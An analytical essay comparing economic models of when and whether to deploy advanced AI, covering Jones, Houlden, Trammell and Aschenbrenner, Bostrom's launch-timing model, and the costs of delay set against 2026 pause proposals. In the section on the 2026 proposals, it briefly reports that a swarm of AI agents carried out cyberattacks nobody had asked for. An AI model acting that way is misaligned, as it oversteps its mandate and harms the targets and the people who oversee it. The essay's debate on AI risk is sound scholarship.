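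These limits are so high because the alternative is never to have the technology. Suppose instead that waiting ten years would bring a safe version that halves the death rate. If we leave consumption aside, waiting would be worth about sixty-four years of welfare and immediate adoption about sixty-seven, so the highest acceptable risk would fall from 25% to 4.5%. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered, and that his calculations apply once it can't be.

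### Growth without AI, and the value of a pause

Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) changes Jones's first model in two ways. The risk now builds up over time, and consumption grows by 2% a year even when the AI is off. Switching it off therefore no longer means giving up all future growth. With a nearly logarithmic curve, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. The change matters less if AI brings growth of 30% a year, because ordinary growth is then a poor substitute.

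Houlden also lets the planner pause before switching the AI on. In one calculation, AI brings 30% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, and a six-month pause for safety research lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. Houlden found that the pause raised welfare only if extra consumption lost its value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. At best, it made the future 3.3% more valuable.

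In another calculation, the planner chooses the length of the pause, and the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of five and thirteen years, which lowered a 1% yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27%, but in many cases the best choice was not to pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error that made this part of the code stop at local optima when better choices existed. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed.

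A pause can be worthwhile even when *γ* is high. With *γ* = 2, AI can never raise yearly welfare by more than a sixth, so a six-month delay loses at most a month's worth of welfare at today's level. At a discount rate of 2%, the future is worth about fifty years of today's welfare, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the total risk of extinction by 0.17 percentage points. Running the AI for two years at a yearly risk of 0.9% instead of 1% would be enough. This rough calculation conflicts with Houlden's six-month results, which aren't mentioned in the correction, so they may need checking too.

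### How much to spend on safety

A planner can also pay to make AI safer. In the 2025 paper that values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000, Jones asks how much of its output a country should spend on AI safety. He notes that Americans cut their economic activity by about 4% of national output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large.

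In his model, one person stands for the whole population and divides each year's income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which the risk either strikes or passes. Jones's main case assumes that:

- the risk of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part;
- the average person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, and future generations count for nothing.

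The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also runs ten million simulations in which he draws the main assumptions at random, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share averages 8.1% of output. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest, where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

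Spending 15.8% of output a year on safety is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value Jones places on a life. Over ten years, the spending adds up to about 1.6 years of output, or roughly $134,000 per American, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person. The mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 version of the model counts the welfare lost to safety spending as if it lasted one year instead of ten. If we count all ten years, even the first dollar of spending in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount is zero. If the risk is instead 5%, the median answer to one question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best share is about 8% a year. The case for heavy spending therefore depends on a higher risk than Jones assumes or on more effective safety research.

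In his slides from October 2025, Jones suggests spending a more modest $100 billion a year, a third of one percent of American output. Ten years of that spending, at about $300 per American each year, would be worth the money if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points. Nobody knows how much it would lower the risk. In comments on the paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stresses that its numbers are hugely uncertain but thinks economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data.

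### Can faster growth make extinction less likely?

Jones treats growth and safety as conflicting goals. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress would usually lower the total risk of extinction. They begin with "state risk", which depends only on the technologies that exist at a given time, such as nuclear weapons or the ability to engineer viruses. If humanity must pass through a dangerous stage of technology, it faces less total risk if it does so quickly.

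The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>, where *X* is the sum of the risks at every future moment. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain however fast we progress. If the risk falls fast enough, *X* is finite, and faster progress makes it smaller. Halting progress would keep today's risk in place for ever, making catastrophe certain eventually.

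They expect the risk to fall because extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, which is also why Jones's planner is cautious. In a fuller model, technology makes life both richer and more dangerous, and a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. At first, people are too poor for any sacrifice to be worthwhile, and the risk rises. As they get richer, they give up a growing share of what they could consume, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if *γ* is above 1, because otherwise people don't become willing to give up consumption for safety quickly enough.

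In their simulation, *γ* is 1.5, today's risk is 0.1% a year and the risk peaks about twenty-five years from now. Humanity has a 65% chance of lasting indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises this by 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, the yearly risk falls by 0.4% of its level each year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The danger in this model therefore lasts for centuries, which is compatible with Thorstad's doubt that a time of perils would be short.

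The jump also raises the short-term risk from 0.10% to 0.12% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people who care mainly about the near future may therefore have a reason to slow technology down, even when those who care about humanity's long-run survival have a reason to speed it up.

### When the argument for speed fails

The argument can fail if safety measures steadily improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total risk is finite. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, catastrophe becomes certain. A planner who responds to danger would tighten safety policy as technology sped up, but a legislature that takes ten years to pass a law might not do so in time.

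Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result also concerns speeding up all technologies together, so it doesn't support speeding up one dangerous technology while the defences against it advance no faster. They note that promoting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the pace of research as a whole. Faster progress also doesn't help if safety measures can't keep up with the dangers of new technology even when people spend all their extra income on safety. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in an early draft that catastrophe may then be impossible to avert.

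The most important exception for AI is risk that comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If each experiment is equally dangerous however quickly the next one follows, speed doesn't directly affect the total risk. If experiments are more dangerous when researchers rush them, speed increases the total. Suppose that a stage of development takes twenty years at the normal pace, that existing technologies add 0.1% of risk a year, and that the transition itself adds 5% at that pace and proportionally more or less at other speeds. The total risk is about 7% at the normal pace, 11% if the stage takes half the time and 6.5% if it takes twice the time. If the transition risk at the normal pace were only 0.5%, finishing in half the time would be safer, with a total of 2% instead of 2.5%.

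2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, quotes a passage from the December 2025 version of the paper that makes the same point. When rushing adds to the danger, the growth rate that minimises risk may be limited, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. 2PM concludes that people escape risk by outrunning it. That goes too far, since a rate above zero can still be well below the present one. In the abstract of that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the safest rate "may easily be high". But whether it is high for AI depends on how the danger of building superintelligence compares with the danger of living without it.

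### One planner, known risks and a curve that nobody has measured

In all these models, a single planner decides by weighing everyone's gains and losses. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that without coordination, risk might not fall as Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect. A commenter in a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, explains that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, which they still fear as they get richer. Jones sees a similar problem with AI companies, which don't bear most of the risk they impose on others, and suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, he adds that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person does.

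The planner also knows the size of the risk, which nobody does in reality. With log utility, the planner should use AI for forty years if the yearly risk is 1%, but not at all if it is 2%. If the planner thinks the two equally likely and must choose *T* in advance, the best choice is about seven and a half years, with an 11% chance of extinction. A planner who could study the system first might do better by waiting. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that adopting a powerful technology later can be best if its harms are irreversible.

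The starting value of six is uncertain too. In his 2025 paper, Jones puts average consumption at $56,000, which lowers the value of a year of life from six years of consumption to about 4.5. A planner with log utility would then run the AI for five years at a yearly risk of 2%, instead of not running it at all. Valuing a life at $14.2 million, as the US Department of Transportation does, brings the value of a year of life back up to 6.3 years of consumption, and the planner would again not run the AI.

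Better data on the value of a statistical life would not settle which curve is right. All three curves give the same price for a tiny risk today, because Jones fits them to the same figure, but they differ enormously for large risks. With *γ* = 2, no sum of money could compensate an average American for a 15% chance of death, while with log utility, a large enough sum could compensate for a 99% chance. Workers in dangerous jobs accept far smaller risks than these, so their wages are little help in choosing between the curves. Houlden also mentions Trammell's suggestion that new products could raise the ceiling on welfare, since even unlimited money couldn't have bought modern medicine a thousand years ago.

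Finally, Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, and that their view would justify more caution. Even a moderate version of this view changes his results. If extinction is twice as bad as the deaths it involves, a 1% yearly risk counts as 2%, and the planner should leave the AI off on all three curves.

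## If only people alive today count, when should superintelligence be launched?

Jones's planner weighs extra consumption against extra risk. Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence would give the most years of life, counting only people who are already alive and mostly leaving money out. He compares the choice to that of a patient with heart disease who could wait for a more skilful surgeon but might die in the meantime.

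### Now or never

The simplest version of the model offers two options, launching today or never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (just over 30). With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

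(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good.

The 97% is a limit on the chance of extinction. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of building one could plausibly be as high as 100%.

An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. One reader of Bostrom's paper asked what would follow if only billionaires lived to 1,400. In a less extreme case, a tenth of people get the treatment and the rest still have 40 years. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the limit is 77%. Nine in ten people would face that risk without gaining any years.

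### How long is it worth waiting?

Safety research may lower the risk over time, so the model needs a launch date. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Launching today carries a risk *p*<sub>0</sub>, which falls at a continuous rate *r*, so the risk after *t* years is *p* = *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. (If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.) A person's expected remaining years are

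*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance they are alive at the launch, times the chance the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

Bostrom finds the best date by setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero. The result is easier to understand if we ask what waiting slightly longer does for someone who is still alive. Expressed as yearly rates, the effects are:

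- They live through the wait, which is worth 1 year.
- The risk at launch falls by *rp*, which is worth *rp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> years.
- They may die before the launch, with probability *m*<sub>0</sub>, and lose the (1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> years they could have expected from it.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two gains no longer exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by *m*<sub>1</sub> gives

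*m*<sub>1</sub> + *rp* = *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*), so *p*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

The risk takes (1/*r*) ln(*p*<sub>0</sub>/*p*\*) years to fall from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*\*, so the best launch date is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

If the risk is already below *p*\*, the best date is today.

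When the risk falls by 10% a year, *p*\* is 18.6%. At that point, waiting gains and loses years of life at the same rate, 28.5 per year of delay. Starting from a risk of 20%, the wait is about eight months, and from 50% it is about 9.4 years. Both waits end at 18.6%, because *p*\* doesn't depend on *p*<sub>0</sub>. Someone who discovers that superintelligence is more dangerous than they thought should therefore wait longer, but launch at the same level of risk.

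| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, an error that a reader found by recomputing it.

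A long wait is best only if the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the risk soon falls low enough to launch. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. With no progress, *p*\* is 97%, the same limit as in the choice between now and never.

Several readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agrees that he chose it somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. Even a million years would raise *p*\* only from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if success gave people only 60 years, *p*\* would fall to 6.4%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% would grow from eight months to almost eleven years.

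The death rate of 2.5% is more questionable. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the world's population. In his model, 2.5%, or 200 million people, die in the first year. The model's average remaining life of 40 years is right, but it spreads the deaths too evenly, since most people alive today will die several decades from now. The condition for *p*\* also holds when the death rate changes over time, as long as *m*<sub>0</sub> is the rate at the moment of launch. If we use 0.9%, to allow for people getting older while they wait, *p*\* is about 7%. The wait from 20% is then between nine and ten years.

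A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch. If they care only about living longer, they have no reason to hurry while the risk of launching is still falling, at least until they are older. The later versions of the model also start from 2.5%, so the waits they give are probably too short.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

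Bostrom next adds three complications, one after another. The table gives the best wait when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Version of the model | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

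Discounting lengthens the best wait before launch, since most of the benefit of success lies centuries away. A better life after launch shortens the wait, but at a discount rate of 3%, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk of catastrophe above 34%. Above that level, people gain more from the fall in risk while they wait than they lose to discounting and the chance of dying before launch.

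When life after launch is sufficiently better than life today, discounting shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If life after launch is twice as good and the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Bostrom models risk aversion with a curve on which an extra year is worth less to someone who already expects many. Jones used the same kind of curve for consumption, and Bostrom applies it to discounted QALYs. The value of *x* QALYs is proportional to *x*<sup>0.74</sup>, with the exponent taken from studies in health economics. Bostrom remarks that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Someone with the preferences he assumes would also refuse that bet, but would accept a 60% chance of twice as many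 QALYs with a 40% chance of immediate death. Anyone who finds that reckless should want a longer wait than the table gives.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research is unlikely to advance at a steady rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have a system that is ready to launch, they can test that very system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns. He divides the time before launch into the period until a system is ready and any deliberate pause after that. In his scenarios, the risk falls as follows:

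1. By 5% or 10% a year until the system is ready.
2. At a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause.
3. By 25% over the next year.
4. By 5% or 10% a year for five more years.
5. By 2% a year from then on.

Suppose that a system will be ready in five years and that the risk, 20% today, falls by 10% a year until then, reaching 11.8%. The best pause is 3.6 months (0.3 years), which lowers the risk to 8.2%. If today's risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. These two lengths recur in Bostrom's results because the two stages of the pause in which the risk falls fastest end at 0.3 and 1.3 years. He chose the lengths of the stages himself, so the results are poor evidence about how long a real pause should last.

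The planner might also be able to make the system ready sooner. If today's risk is 20%, the best plan is to skip the five years of preparation and then pause for 1.3 years. This moves the launch four years earlier but raises the risk at launch from 8.2% to 10.5%. If today's risk is 80%, it is better to take the full five years and then pause for three more.

Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Developers would build the system quickly, then be prepared to slow down before scaling it up and deploying it widely. A delay is most useful at that point because a year of research improves safety more when researchers can study the finished system.

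The case for hurrying depends on the model's assumption that the burst of progress is just as fast whether researchers have had twenty years to prepare or none. That assumption may well be false. If the later tests need the early work to be informative, skipping that work would waste part of the pause.

The developer must also be able to stop once the system is ready. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that lead at a few months, which might be enough for a pause of 3.6 months but hardly for one of 1.3 years. For a closer race, he suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

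Other kinds of pause worry Bostrom more. If one comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. One reader replied that several items on his list describe a pause that fails to stop development, so they don't count against one that succeeds. That is fair, but the case for a pause still depends on how likely it is to fail.

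### Letting tests decide

A fixed launch date makes little sense if researchers will learn how dangerous the system is as they work. In another version of Bostrom's model, the planner begins the pause without knowing the risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, with a chance of failing equal to its current risk. After each result, the planner updates the odds and decides whether to launch or keep working.

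Tests can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the planner no longer holds back systems that keep passing. Expected welfare rises by less than 4% in both scenarios.

The gains are small partly because the tests are weak. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five, and one with a 10% chance passes nine times out of ten, so it is hard to tell them apart from a few passes. Bostrom also points out that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

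### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date for the average person is too late for some people and too early for others. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, changing *m*<sub>0</sub> in the basic formula shows that someone with ten years left should want a launch in about four months, at a risk of 48%. Someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly thirteen years, until the risk is 13%. People who are poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

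This gives prioritarians, who favour the worse off, a reason to launch sooner. The sick and the old also can't wait for a safer launch. Bostrom argues that the same reasoning applies to poor countries. Although their populations are younger, lives there are so much shorter that people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

How strong the argument is depends on how the length of a life affects how well off someone is. Bostrom considers four views.

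| Who counts as worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|
| People with fewer years left | Earlier |
| People who have lived fewer years so far | Later |
| People whose lives will be shorter in total | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| People who might die before about seventy | Much later |

He rejects the second view with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at thirty, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to fifty. It seems implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years.

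The fourth view weakens the case for haste the most. It holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond that age adds little, which Bostrom compares to filling a cup. On this view, a thirty-year-old would gain little from 1,400 years of life and could lose the forty years that matter most. The young would also be the worst off, because they can't be sure of reaching seventy, so prioritarians would give their interests more weight.

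Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He says even old people in poor health usually want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that years after seventy are worth a lot to the people living them, but not that missing one's thousandth birthday is as bad as missing one's fortieth.

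Differences in age might also keep a launch from ever happening. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait, each new group will have reasons to put off the launch for decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the date.

### People who want humanity to survive

Most people care about more than how long they and others now alive will live. Jan Kulveit, commenting on an online version of Bostrom's paper, points out that people also want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replies that concern for family can favor either a later or an earlier launch. An old woman might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for hers. This reply covers only relatives who are already alive. Bostrom leaves the wish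 for humanity to survive to a separate analysis, which he has not yet written.

Another critic objected that the same reasoning would have justified any earlier generation in risking the existence of everyone born since for a small chance of immortality. If the choice were between launching now and never launching, a 3% chance of success would have been enough. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future, so their conduct fits a concern for existing people better than an equal concern for everyone who might ever live. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

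The critic seems right about this, and even a modest concern for later generations makes a large difference. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. The sacrifice is very uneven, though, because at the model's death rate almost a quarter of the people now alive would die during those eleven years, while the rest would have a better chance of a very long life.

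At the other extreme, someone might care only about whether humanity survives. Binder's timing model of 2021, which Bostrom cites, deals with this case. Let *h* be the yearly chance of extinction from other threats that superintelligence could prevent. The best moment to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportion to its present size, at exactly the rate *h*. If the danger from AI falls at a rate *r*, that happens when it reaches

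*h*/(*h* + *r*).

This is the formula for *p*\* with *h* in place of *m*<sub>0</sub> and with no deaths after a successful launch. If *h* is 0.1% and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the launch should wait until that risk is just under 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes 29 years. The two models' results differ so much because the yearly loss from waiting is 2.5% when we count individual deaths, but only 0.1% when we count the chance that humanity ends.

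### A gamble with everyone or the death of most

In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the risk in his formulas could stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One critic pointed out that a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors live for 1,400 years in either case. Nearly everyone would find it horrific to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Yet for anyone who cares at all about later generations, the gamble is worse than the certain killing, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. Parfit gave the same reason in his argument about nuclear war.

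Bostrom gave three replies:

- The calculation shows when a launch would raise life expectancy. It doesn't show that a risk of up to 97% is acceptable, and it leaves out much that matters.
- Going out and killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to advance, even if the consequences are equally bad.
- Choosing the victims by lot gives everyone the same chance but leaves some with centuries of life and others with nothing. Some people object to unequal outcomes even when the chances were equal.

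The second and third replies give reasons to think the lottery is worse than the gamble, but not that the gamble is good. The critic's comparison is most troubling for someone who accepts the ex ante view, which judges a risk by each person's prospects. If the victims are drawn by lot, everyone has the same prospects in the lottery as in the gamble, so anyone who rejects the lottery on ex ante grounds must also reject the gamble.

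### What if ordinary medicine gets there first?

The case for haste assumes that people will keep dying at today's rate until the launch. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would change the answer, and that they could do so before anyone had received them. If we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might be best to wait fifty years to launch superintelligence, because fewer people would die in those fifty years than in ten years at today's rate.

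He tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as a system is ready. In the scenario with five years of preparation and a risk of 50% today, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.1. It doesn't grow further because he discounts the future at 3% a year, and impatient people still want the better life that superintelligence would bring. With a discount rate of 1.5% and a risk of 80% when the system is ready, the pause can last more than thirty years. He also tests the opposite case, in which new weapons or a war double the death rate, and the best pause becomes shorter or stays the same.

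One reader complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow and that expensive treatments would take time to reach most of the world. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which he counted as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. He gave no probability, so the main results still apply only if medicine does not improve much without superintelligence.

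### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom treats counting only existing people as one component of a more complicated ethics and works out what it implies by itself, as he did for the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste*. He says he would not argue that it is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He leaves out possibilities he calls arcane, such as minds inside computers having interests of their own, or our world being a simulation. He also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

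Critics doubt that people who quote the paper will mention these limits. Kulveit expects them to repeat the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan without the moral premise. Bostrom called that plausible, and said he had no comparative advantage at keeping to a message. When another critic complained that the central assumption should have come first, Bostrom pointed out that "existing people" is in the title. But in the paper's conclusion, he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only if we ignore later generations.

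Häggström calls the passage on the paper's scope "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown the reckless policy that his calculations seem to recommend. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. He also objects that the model is based on what is supposedly good for people instead of what they want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to a thousand.

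## What does a year's delay of AI cost, and what does it buy?

If AI would have prevented all of the 62 million deaths that occur each year, delaying it by a year means that 62 million people die who would have lived. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of the people now alive, on average. If only the deaths of people now alive count, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.08 points.

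| Share of deaths that AI would have prevented | Lives lost in a one-year delay | Break-even cut in risk for one year | Break-even cut for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.78 points | 7.8 points |
| Half | 31 million | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| A tenth | 6.2 million | 0.08 points | 0.78 points |
| A hundredth | 620,000 | 0.008 points | 0.08 points |

Two corrections lower these thresholds. First, the people AI would save survive only if the launch doesn't kill everyone, so at a risk of 20% the first figure for one year falls from 0.78 points to 0.63. Second, most people who die in any year are old. If AI cured their diseases without slowing ageing, each might gain ten years, whereas the average person would lose forty in an extinction, so the threshold would fall from 0.78 points to about 0.2. If AI stopped ageing, as Bostrom supposes in his model, old and young would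 lose equally long lives and the second correction would disappear.

Delay also postpones gains in income. Jones values the average remaining life at 180 years of consumption. If a one-off 10% rise in everyone's consumption came a year late, the loss would therefore be equivalent to a risk of about 0.06 percentage points. Sustained faster growth would make the loss from delay much larger, because people would be poorer than they could have been for the rest of their lives.

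Barnett, who wants faster AI development, would clearly accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The one-year delay would save 800 million lives in expectation, and AI could have prevented at most 62 million deaths in that year. The ten-year delay would save 80 million lives in expectation, but Barnett says that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. That figure is too high, because at today's rate 620 million people will die in a decade from all causes. His conclusion still holds if AI would have prevented more than 13% of those deaths.

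Barnett's examples are ten points a year and a tenth of a point a year, and most of the disagreement about delay falls between them.

### Which benefits would come later?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Researchers have so far measured smaller benefits. Some of the best evidence comes from a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. These figures don't show how many lives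 the method saves.

Hospitals can adopt this kind of screening while developers pause work on stronger models, and trials of existing drugs can continue too. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval, of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico found with AI. The company calls the trial the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

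Delaying AI by a year can delay a cure by a year, even when trials are slow. If a future model would discover a cure that takes five years to test, getting the model a year later still means getting the cure a year later. Delay does less harm when something other than AI is holding the cure back, for example if researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test.

The evidence of economic benefits is also modest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". These effects come from construction and recent models, so stronger systems could have larger ones.

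Barnett expects the largest gains to come from general-purpose agents, with much smaller gains from specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He argues that medical progress depends on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because nobody could yet liquefy helium on a large scale.

If Barnett is right, a pause would postpone the most valuable benefits, but these are also the least certain. The nearly certain benefits come from existing models, which people could keep using during a pause. A pause could make these models more widely available, since companies could serve customers with the computers they now use for research.

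### The proposals of 2026

In his September essay, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The attacks did little damage, but he feared that more capable agents with similar goals could do a great deal. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

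He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also require risk assessments and independent tests. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

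Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects. Its current models stayed on sale. For the first 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making AI more capable.

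These measures delay AI by much less than the headline figures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Waiting periods delay AI longer because they recur with each new model and slow the research itself. For waiting periods, the table gives the delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The last two columns assume that AI would prevent every death.

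| Measure | Median delay | Lives lost | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 340,000–510,000 | 0.004–0.006 points |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 4 weeks | 4.8 million | 0.06 points |
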